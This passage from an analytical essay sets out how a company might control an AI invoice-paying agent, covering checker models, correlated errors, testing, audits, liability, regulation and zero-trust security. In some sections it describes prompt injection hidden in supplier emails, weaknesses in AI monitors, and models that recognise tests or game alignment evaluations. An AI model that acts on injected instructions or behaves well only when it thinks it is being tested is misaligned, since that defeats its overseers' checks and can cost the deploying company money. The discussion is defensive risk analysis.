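Suppose the company adds a checker, a second model that reads each invoice and flags payments that look wrong. This follows Nadella's principle of model diversity, under which no model should verify its own work. But the company then has what Nadella calls "nested black boxes", with an opaque model inside an opaque harness, checked by another opaque model. If the checker misses a false invoice, engineers can't trace the reason any better than they could trace the agent's mistakes.

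The two models can also fail together. If both read the supplier's email, an attacker can hide one instruction in it for the agent and another for the checker. The company can avoid this by showing the checker only the payment details and the purchase order, but then the checker can't detect when the agent has misread the email.

The company should let the checker hold payments but never release them or raise a limit. A compromised checker could then delay genuine payments or fail to hold fraudulent ones, but it could not send money that the payment service would have refused. Nadella therefore treats cross-checking as an addition to controls outside the models. If the company raised its payment limit from 10,000 euros to 50,000 because it had a checker, payments between those amounts would depend only on the two models. Outside testers have found weaknesses in model-based monitors, including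 the monitoring that Anthropic uses for its own agents (METR, 2026).

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose the agent and the checker each miss 5% of faulty invoices. If their misses are independent, the checker is no more likely to miss an invoice because the agent missed it. In that case, 0.25% of faulty invoices get past both (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025).

Some invoices are harder than others, however, and similar models tend to find the same ones hard. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both models miss exactly the same invoices. When each model misses a share p, the share that both miss is:

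p² + ρp(1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.5, the probability that the agent and the checker both miss a faulty invoice is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%. Out of 1,000 faulty invoices, the agent misses 50. An independent checker would catch 47 or 48 of those, but this one catches about 24. The checker is still worth having, but a company that assumed independence would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of about ten.

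### How often models make the same mistakes

Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models that erred at random would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar errors, across 130 models and using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

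More recent models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different providers, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A checker from another provider may therefore not be independent of the model it checks.

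Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong for 29 of the 319. Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, which is less likely when the error is a wrong amount on an invoice.

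Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones, which anyone can download (a correlation of 0.07). But the small models were wrong about 34% of the time, compared with 11% for the leading ones. If these averages held for a typical pair, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of questions, only slightly less than the 5.3% for two leading models from different providers. The mixed pair would also disagree on about 35% of questions instead of 11%, and a person would have to settle each disagreement.

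Models also tend to be lenient towards answers like their own. A judge may mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that this inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. The judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to theirs, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave the smaller Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

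Models also favour their own work when they aren't told whose work they are judging. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers with the names hidden. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. The quality of the answers cannot explain this gap, because every model ranked the same text. Giving the judges a scoring guide did not remove the preference. If the invoice company uses one model as both agent and checker, a different prompt for each role may not make the checker impartial.

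Nobody has shown that these correlations apply to invoices, so the company should measure its own. Suppose it gives both models 400 invoices with known faults. Each model misses 20, and 10 of those are missed by both. That is 2.5% of the invoices, which means a correlation of about 0.47. If the models' errors were independent, they would share only one miss on average.

The company can detect some of the errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proposes counting the contradictions that the models have in common. If both models answer "yes" when asked whether an invoice matches its order, and "yes" again when asked whether it differs, both have answered one of the two questions wrongly. The count is a minimum for the number of shared errors, because two models that are consistently wrong in the same way do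 not contradict themselves.

A different kind of checker may help more than a different model, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised judging models still shared errors with general language models. The payment service's check against purchase orders is more promising because it does not interpret text, so confusing wording in an invoice will not affect it.

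### Testing the whole system

Checking individual payments does not show whether the log, the payment limits and the brake work together. Nadella's principle of verifiability requires continuous tests of the whole system, including when parts of it fail. The invoice company could run tests like these on a copy of the system with invented money:

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| An invoice has a misplaced decimal point | The payment waits for a manager |
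| An invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a new account | No money goes to that account |
| The log stops accepting entries | The payment service holds every payment |
| Two payments arrive together when only one fits under the daily limit | The service sends only one |
| A hostile program takes the agent's place | The service refuses everything outside the policy |

The last test suits a company that assumes its model is compromised. Engineers disconnect the model and write a short program that uses the agent's credentials to misbehave. The program requests payments of 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 euros, tries to pay an unregistered account, repeats an old payment and tries to edit the supplier register. Waiting for the model to try these things by itself might take a long time.

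The payment service follows fixed rules, so its test results stay valid until someone changes the service or its rules. Engineers still have to test combinations of requests and their timing, because a service that handles single requests correctly may fail when several arrive at once.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the harness, the agent's standing instructions or the policy. A harness update can matter as much as a new model. For example, if it changes how the harness condenses old text, the agent may lose an instruction to wait, as Yue's email agent did. The company should also ask the provider for a fixed version of the model, because the provider could otherwise update the model under the same product name, which would make the earlier results out of date.

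Running every test after every small change may take too long. The company could instead run the fixed tests of the payment service, which take minutes, and put a sample of invoices through the agent. It could save the full set of tests for a new model or a major change to the harness, as long as the new version has no access to real money until it passes.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the company tests the agent on 300 representative invoices and it handles all of them correctly. The agent may still make mistakes on others. If its failure rate were p, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

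The agent handles 40 invoices a day, or 200 in a working week, so a 1% failure rate would mean about two failures a week. If the agent passes every test, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly the highest plausible failure rate. The company receives 10,000 invoices a year, so showing that the agent fails no more than once a year would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, equal to three years' worth of invoices.

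If one of the 300 tests fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The company can fix the fault, but it then needs new tests, because the original 300 were run on the system before the fix. It also has to count the rounds that included failures, because an agent can pass a round by chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If the company made 20 trivial changes and retested after each, it would have a 63% chance of at least one clean round, even though the agent's failure rate was still 1%.

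"Representative" means that the test invoices resemble the real ones in the right proportions, but an attacker does not send representative invoices. If one wording in a million fools the agent, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day. Simulated attacks should therefore come from people who are trying to fool the agent, and the company should not turn their results into a weekly failure rate.

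### Tests that the model recognises

The 1% figure also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. If it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 60 measure its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%, or ten failures a week. If it recognises every test, the company learns nothing about how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. The company usually won't know how many tests the agent recognised.

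This matters most for a model that hides aims of its own. It matters less for honest errors, since a model that misreads commas will probably misread them in a test too. Relatedly, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether models score well on alignment tests merely because training has taught them to game the tests.

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher at OpenAI, goes further and argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how they would behave without human constraints. It predicts that models will recognise situations designed to tempt them, and will seem increasingly aligned even when they are not. This is one researcher's judgement rather than an experimental result, but if it is right, more tests of the same kind will not fix the problem.

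Unlike the researcher, the invoice company does not need to know how the agent would behave without constraints, as long as the constraints hold. If the agent behaves well because it believes someone is watching, good behaviour in a test is some evidence of how it will behave in ordinary work when someone really is watching. It is much weaker evidence of what the agent would do if it found a gap in the controls.

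The company can make its tests harder to recognise by mixing false invoices into the agent's normal work, using real formats and amounts. These should name the same test supplier as the stop drills, so that the company loses no money if the agent fails a test. The hostile program avoids the problem because it tests the payment service, which can't recognise a test and behave differently.

### What makes an audit independent

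Under Nadella's principle of independent auditability, no single model should control both what the system does and the evidence about it. The same reasoning applies to the people involved, because a company that designs its own tests may avoid the ones it expects to fail. Independent auditors need to be able to choose what they examine, obtain evidence without the help of the company they are auditing, and report bad news without losing their access or income.

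AI providers have started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, partly because tests of a finished model miss too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

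On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Its stated standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). The terms differ considerably:

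| Assessor | What it gets | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff on site, with company equipment and internal tools | The right to require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | A first assessment limited to that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | The right to request redactions, and control over statements based only on talks with employees |
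| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected tests | Approval of staff and extra access, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, remove evidence for them, and it did so in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers can therefore see how much they have to take on trust, although they cannot check that evidence.

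OpenAI's assessors have similar rights. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce is taking no payment, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), do not let OpenAI redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something that Apollo cannot establish independently, Apollo may publish it only with a formal statement from OpenAI, but may disclose that OpenAI refused to give one. Goodfire's work is less like an audit because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

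These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

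Broader access would not settle whether an evaluator is independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR itself disclosed the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline an audit. METR has since publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it, but Anthropic can still withdraw its access.

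### What a company can check without special access

The invoice company will not be able to place six people inside Anthropic or OpenAI. It cannot inspect how a provider trained its model, look for a backdoor in the training data or read the provider's internal incident reports. It can read the published assessments, and should note which version of the model they cover, what the provider redacted and whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material. A favourable assessment would still not show that the company's own payment service works.

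That service, the log and the brake belong to the company, so it can let an auditor examine them in full. The auditor should report to the board rather than the accounts department, and should write some of the test invoices without telling the people who run the agent. Neither the agent nor the checker should choose which payments the auditor sees. Ordinary software can draw a random sample from the bank statement, since the statement also includes any payments missing from the log.

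Such a sample could expose the fraudster who submits one false invoice a day. One payment in 41 would be false, so a random sample of 300 from a year's payments would contain about seven false ones. The paperwork for these might look perfect, so the auditor would have to check that the goods arrived by asking the people who supposedly ordered them.

By the end of the year, though, the company would have lost 500,000 euros. If the auditor checked 25 payments a month instead, which is the same amount of work, the auditor would have about a 71% chance of picking at least one false payment within two months. The loss by then would be about 83,000 euros.

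## Choosing who supplies the controls and who answers for failures

The invoice company owns its payment service and its log, but it may buy many of the other controls, including the agent's identity, the container the agent runs in and the software that monitors it. Nadella wants to separate supplying a model from controlling it. A company that buys its controls still has to trust their supplier, and it needs to know in advance who pays when a control fails.

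### Five possible suppliers

The company can get controls from the model's provider, from the business that runs its cloud or operating systems, from an independent vendor or from open-source projects, or it can build them. The options differ roughly as follows:

| Supplier | Independence | Coverage | Cost | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | None for its own models | The model, its traces and often the harness | Often part of the model's price | High, since the controls go when the model goes |
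| Cloud or operating-system company | Partial, if it also sells or invests in models | Accounts, files and devices on its own platform | Low at first for existing customers | High, since identities, policies and logs sit together |
| Independent vendor | Usually good | Several models and clouds, where it has a connection | Another subscription and another supplier to vet | Moderate |
| Open-source project | Good, since anyone can inspect the code | Whatever the company connects it to | No licence fee, but skilled staff | Low |
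| The company itself | Full | Its own business rules | Staff to build and maintain it | Low, but few people may understand it |

Independence is one consideration among others. A provider can notice the same attack on hundreds of customers, which no single customer could do. An independent vendor's product may need to read every request and be able to block any of them, which adds another system with powerful access inside the company.

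A mix of its own and outside controls suits the invoice company best. It should write the payment rules itself, because only it knows which orders are open, but buy or download the container, because a small company is unlikely to build a better one than an operating-system maker. It should also avoid getting the agent, the permissions and the only log from one supplier. When Copilot failed to log some file access in 2025, Microsoft, which made the assistant and kept the log, also decided whether to tell customers.

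The company can measure how locked in it is to a vendor by exporting its policy, its log and its list of agents once a year and loading them into another system. The four payment rules would move easily, but thousands of file permissions tied to one vendor's identities would not. Old logs may be useless if only the vendor's software can read them.

### How the essay serves Microsoft

Microsoft sells products for managing identities, devices and agents, and it released MXC three days before the essay. A company that distrusts every model has less reason to pay extra for a trusted provider and more reason to pay for a layer that controls all its models. If models become interchangeable, Microsoft gains from owning that layer.

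Nadella had argued for such a layer before, on other grounds. In *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, published on 14 June 2026, he warned of "a few models that eat everything they see", as IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* reported. He feared these models would absorb whole industries' expertise, and Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) quotes his prediction that "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". He wanted companies to build systems on top of the models to accumulate their employees' knowledge. According to unhypedai's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable*, he was also protecting Microsoft's position as the place where companies keep and control such systems.

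In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella described Microsoft's opportunity as being "a trusted purveyor of a platform".

The second essay, *The Reverse Information Paradox*, came out on 12 July. According to PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026), the essay inverts an idea from a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In Arrow's paradox, a seller often has to reveal information to sell it, and may then find that nobody needs to pay for it. Nadella argued that the buyer of AI now has the problem, because a company pays for the model and also has to reveal its own knowledge to make the model useful. When a clerk corrects the invoice agent's handling of part-deliveries, for example, the correction reveals how the company works.

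Nadella proposed a "trust boundary" around a company's data, tests and records of use. Nothing would cross it without consent. He also wanted the software that coordinates the work to be independent of any one model. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* pointed out that Microsoft sells products for each step. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) added that Microsoft has put billions into both OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies Nadella was warning about. Customers give away less when their contract forbids the provider to train on their data, as many business contracts do.

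On 6 December, in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Nadella (2026) argued on cost grounds that companies should send hard work to the most capable models and routine work to smaller ones. He also promoted GitHub Copilot Fusion, a Microsoft product that combines several models. He linked cost to containment, since a company that uses an extraordinarily capable but unaligned model for routine work may take on more insider risk than the job requires.

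Nadella's reasons changed from one essay to the next, but each time he advised companies to keep something of their own between themselves and any single model. The December advice also makes the October advice harder to follow. Nadella imagines a company adopting a new model and removing it two days later. Under the principle of verifiability, each change would require new tests, including simulated attacks and the tests of business results that the December essay recommends.

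### Whether an interested party can be right

Microsoft's commercial interest is a reason to check Nadella's argument, but it does not make the argument false. Ojha wrote in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, a response to the June essay, that Microsoft owns the place where companies' data and permissions sit, but that Nadella was "probably right" anyway. The Next Web concluded that the core of the July essay holds up without the sales pitch.

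Agreement from other sellers is weak evidence for outside controls. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, made a similar case in July, but Nolan noted that Palantir sells a platform that lets companies use any model without exposing their knowledge. The 1970s papers are better evidence, since nobody wrote them to sell a product for AI models. The risk of losing access to a model also gives companies a reason to have a second one. Nolan reported that some began considering more than one provider after the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models.

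The invoice company could follow most of Nadella's advice without buying anything from Microsoft. Its payment limits, daily comparison with the bank statement, auditor's copy of the latest hash and stop setting don't depend on any Microsoft product. Other operating systems can confine programs, and other vendors sell identity systems. The exceptions are access to reasoning traces, which depends on the model's provider, and incident disclosure, which depends on every supplier. A company that already uses Windows and Microsoft accounts may still find Microsoft's products the easiest choice, so Microsoft can profit from the advice even if it is sound.

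Another test is whether Microsoft follows the principles itself, and its record is mixed. MXC is open source and works with other companies' agents, which helps customers keep independent controls. But its launch post described no emergency brake, and the Intune limits were still in private preview in late November. The worst example is Microsoft's plan not to tell customers about the Copilot flaw. That was a year before Nadella's essay, so Microsoft's handling of the next such flaw will better show whether it follows the principles now.

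Microsoft now wants governments to adopt much of the design. Its December policy framework, *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), recommends that every agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task. For systems whose failure would have serious consequences, it also recommends a tested "safety brake" that someone outside the system controls. In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) accused Microsoft of double standards and argued that its push for rules looks like an attempt to hold back smaller rivals. Whatever the motive, rules can hold back smaller rivals because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers.

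Nadella does not apply his argument to the supplier of the controls. If a company remains responsible despite a model provider's assurances, it also remains responsible despite Microsoft's. An administrator's account that can change every agent's permissions is more dangerous than any one agent, so major changes should require two people's approval. The invoice company should also ask whether the vendor's staff can change the company's policy, and whether the company would see a record if they did.

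### What the contract leaves with the deployer

If the invoice agent sends 9,000 euros to the wrong supplier, the company still owes that amount to the right one. It may recover the money from the supplier that received it, but it cannot tell the unpaid supplier to collect from the model's provider.

A tribunal in British Columbia applied similar reasoning in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. A single small-claims ruling does not settle the law elsewhere, but this one fits Nadella's view that a company cannot outsource responsibility for what AI does on its behalf.

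Whether the company can recover its loss from the provider depends mainly on their contract. Contracts for business software commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the company pays 12,000 euros a year for the model and loses 500,000 euros to false invoices over a year, such a cap would limit its claim to 2.4% of the loss.

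The company would also have to show that the provider was at fault. If the model, the harness and the cloud service come from three suppliers, each can blame the other two. A record of the versions in use would help, as would settling some questions in the contract:

- How much notice must the supplier give before it changes the model or the harness?
- How soon must it report an incident, and to whom?
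- Which records must it keep and hand over for an investigation?
- Does a higher cap apply if the supplier's own security failed?

A small customer may have to accept the standard terms. Its payment limits then also determine how much of its own money it can lose, so it should set them no higher than it can afford to lose. It can insure against larger losses, after checking whether the policy excludes those caused by AI.

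The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not cover a company's lost payments. It treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damage to personal property. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

Someone inside the company also has to be responsible. Nadella said at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November that agents need identities, permissions and audit trails, as employees do. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, added that organisations already keep registers of employees who may commit money, and asked how many agents are on them. The invoice agent's entry could name the accounts manager as its owner and state its payment limits.

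### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, but its main rules for deployers cover only "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses in areas such as employment, education and credit. Paying invoices is not one of the listed uses, but an agent the company used to rank job applicants would normally count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the Act requires such a system to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

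Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

These duties fall short of Nadella's principles in some respects. The Act does not expressly require tamper-evident logs, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. If a company kept them only that long, an auditor who discovered a year-long fraud would find half the evidence gone.

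A deployer legally becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A company that turned its invoice agent into a tool for ranking applicants would therefore take on a provider's heavier duties.

Most of these rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. Those with the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

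### American laws for large developers

Three American states have passed laws on advanced AI, but they bind companies that develop it:

| Law | Whom it mainly binds | Main duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
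| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

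Most companies that use models do not train them on this scale, so the laws place no duties on them. The laws also do not guarantee that a deployer will hear about an incident. In California, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised summaries once a year. The definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a model that paid thousands of false invoices for hundreds of customers.

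*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies and President Trump also signed a voluntary agreement in September that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

### What Nadella wants companies to disclose

Under Nadella's seventh principle, companies should tell affected people about a failure and share its lessons with the industry. He wants the lessons to include "implementation details that change the behavior of agents at runtime", meaning while the agents are working.

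He gives no examples of these details, but the model's name is not enough. They would reasonably include the agent's standing instructions, the harness version, the available tools, the safety filters and any rule for switching to another model. They matter because the same model can behave very differently with a different harness and instructions, as OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face break-in showed. If a company follows Nadella's December advice and sends different requests to different models, it also has to disclose which model handled the failed request.

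Suppose a harness update causes the invoice agent to pay 12 orders before the goods arrive. A useful notice might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | The agent paid 12 orders early, for 24,000 euros in total |
| When | From 3 March, when the update was installed, to 5 March |
| Runtime details | The new harness shortened long emails and dropped the delivery date |
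| Which control failed | The payment service checked for an open order, but not for delivery |
| Prevention | The service now requires a delivery record from the warehouse |

The company would send this to the harness maker and its auditor, and to any affected supplier. Other companies with the same harness would benefit most from the warning. The harness maker has to pass it on to them because it knows who they are and the invoice company doesn't.

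Existing law seldom requires this. The closest match is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under it, a company that processes personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer must then normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, and must inform the people concerned if the breach puts them at high risk. But the 12 early payments exposed nobody's data, and a missing log entry may not count as a breach either.

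Microsoft signed the Paris Call, a broader commitment, on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories. Developers of frontier models promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms, similar to Nadella's emergency brake, to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use.

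The Paris Call is weaker on incidents. Its signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious ones and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They describe sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies, but they do not mention the businesses that use the models and set no deadline. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak. Nadella's principle would require more than this commitment, which Microsoft signed a month later.

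### The case for disclosure and the reasons companies hold back

Disclosure is especially useful for AI because many companies share the same few models and harnesses. If one customer finds an instruction that makes an agent ignore a payment hold, the same instruction may work on thousands of other customers' agents. A company can also disclose what it knows before it understands the whole incident, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

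Companies have good reasons to hold back some details. Attackers can reuse an instruction that fooled one agent if it is published before suppliers have fixed the weakness. The record may contain customers' personal data or a harness maker's trade secrets, and an early explanation may be wrong. Other reasons mainly serve the companies themselves, since an admission can lose them customers or help someone sue.

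Separate channels would reduce the conflict. Microsoft recommends that governments distinguish between compulsory reports of defined critical incidents, joint work to contain them, and protected sharing of weaknesses, near misses and warning signs. American aviation has long had protected sharing, which lets pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA. Protection makes people more willing to report, but it could let a supplier warn its competitors and the government without telling its customers.

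A supplier can tell affected customers at once that a control has failed and how to limit the damage, without explaining how to exploit the weakness. It can publish the technical details once most customers have the fix. If the fix takes months, customers need enough information to decide whether to switch the agent off in the meantime.

The invoice company has no legal power to make its suppliers do this, but it can ask for it in the contract. It can also look at how each supplier handled its last serious flaw and prefer one that has published several detailed reports to one that has published none. A supplier with no published incidents may have had none, or may not have disclosed them.

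## How the design compares with zero-trust security

Many companies already run a security programme called zero trust, which checks each request for access, even when it comes from inside the company's network. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, responded to Nadella's essay by saying that AI needs its own zero-trust era. If the invoice company has such a programme, it already has much of the control layer that Nadella describes, but an agent can pass every check and still do harm.

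### Where zero trust came from

Older company networks relied on a firewall at the perimeter to keep outsiders out, but anyone who got past it could reach a great deal inside. An attacker who took over a receptionist's laptop might move on to the payroll server, a step security engineers call lateral movement.

The US Department of Defense published an early alternative, called "black core", that protected individual transactions instead of the perimeter. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trusting a device because of its place on the network. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has become the standard description. It compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through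 one security checkpoint and everyone beyond it counts as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting.

The description has seven tenets:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect.
2. Secure all communication, even inside the company's own network.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
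4. Decide by a policy that can take account of identity, the state of the device, behaviour and circumstances such as the time.
5. Monitor the security of every device, and trust none of them automatically.
6. Check identity and permission before allowing access, and keep reassessing them afterwards.
7. Collect as much information as possible about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve security.

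Rose and colleagues present these as ideals that a company may not fully reach.

### The path of one request

Suppose a clerk wants to open the supplier register from a company laptop. A program on the laptop sends the request to the policy decision point, where the policy engine makes the decision and the policy administrator carries it out. The engine checks the clerk's identity and permissions, whether the laptop has its security updates, and the requirements for opening the register. It may also consider the clerk's usual behaviour and reports of current attacks. It then logs its decision.

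If the engine allows the request, the policy administrator sets up an encrypted connection between the laptop and a gateway in front of the register. The gateway and the program on the laptop together form the policy enforcement point, which opens, monitors and closes the connection. The policy administrator can pause the session until the clerk logs in again. It can also end the session when the work is finished, when time runs out or when a security alert arrives.

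This resembles the reference monitor of the 1970s, but the policy engine may be much harder to analyse. It can weight some kinds of information more than others, and the formula may be a vendor's secret. A rule that refuses any payment above 10,000 euros is far easier to check. If the invoice company uses a weighted score, the score should only be able to tighten the agent's limits.

The timing of the checks also matters more for an agent. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as deciding on each request, but their third tenet grants access by the session, and they accept that the last check may have been "sometime recently". That is reasonable for a clerk who opens a few files a day. But the payment service might recheck an agent's permission only once an hour while allowing one payment every five minutes. If a manager withdrew the permission just after a check, the agent could still spend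 the whole daily limit of 100,000 euros before the next one.

### What it means to assume breach

Microsoft sums up zero trust in three principles: verify explicitly, use least privilege and assume breach. Assuming breach means designing a system as though an attacker is already inside it, so that taking over one account gives the attacker as little as possible. Rose and colleagues likewise describe "a network viewed as compromised".

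Nadella's advice to assume that the model is compromised goes further than zero trust. Under zero trust, a company assumes that an attacker may control some account or device but does not know which. Its checks help it find out, and it can allow more access when it is more confident. If it discovers that a device is compromised, it may block all of that device's connections. A company that applied this rule to an agent it already considered compromised would have to switch the agent off immediately.

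Nadella wants the agent to keep working. The company therefore can't base the agent's limits on how trustworthy it seems, and has to base them on how much harm each action could do. The two designs compare as follows:

| | Zero trust | Nadella's design |
|---|---|---|
| What the company distrusts | Network location, and every user and device until it passes a check | The model, even after it passes every check |
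| What it verifies | Identity, permission and the condition of the device | Permission, the work itself and the behaviour of the whole system |
| When | Before each session, and again during it | Before an action, during the task and afterwards |
| Who verifies | The policy engine | Controls outside the model, together with people and other models |
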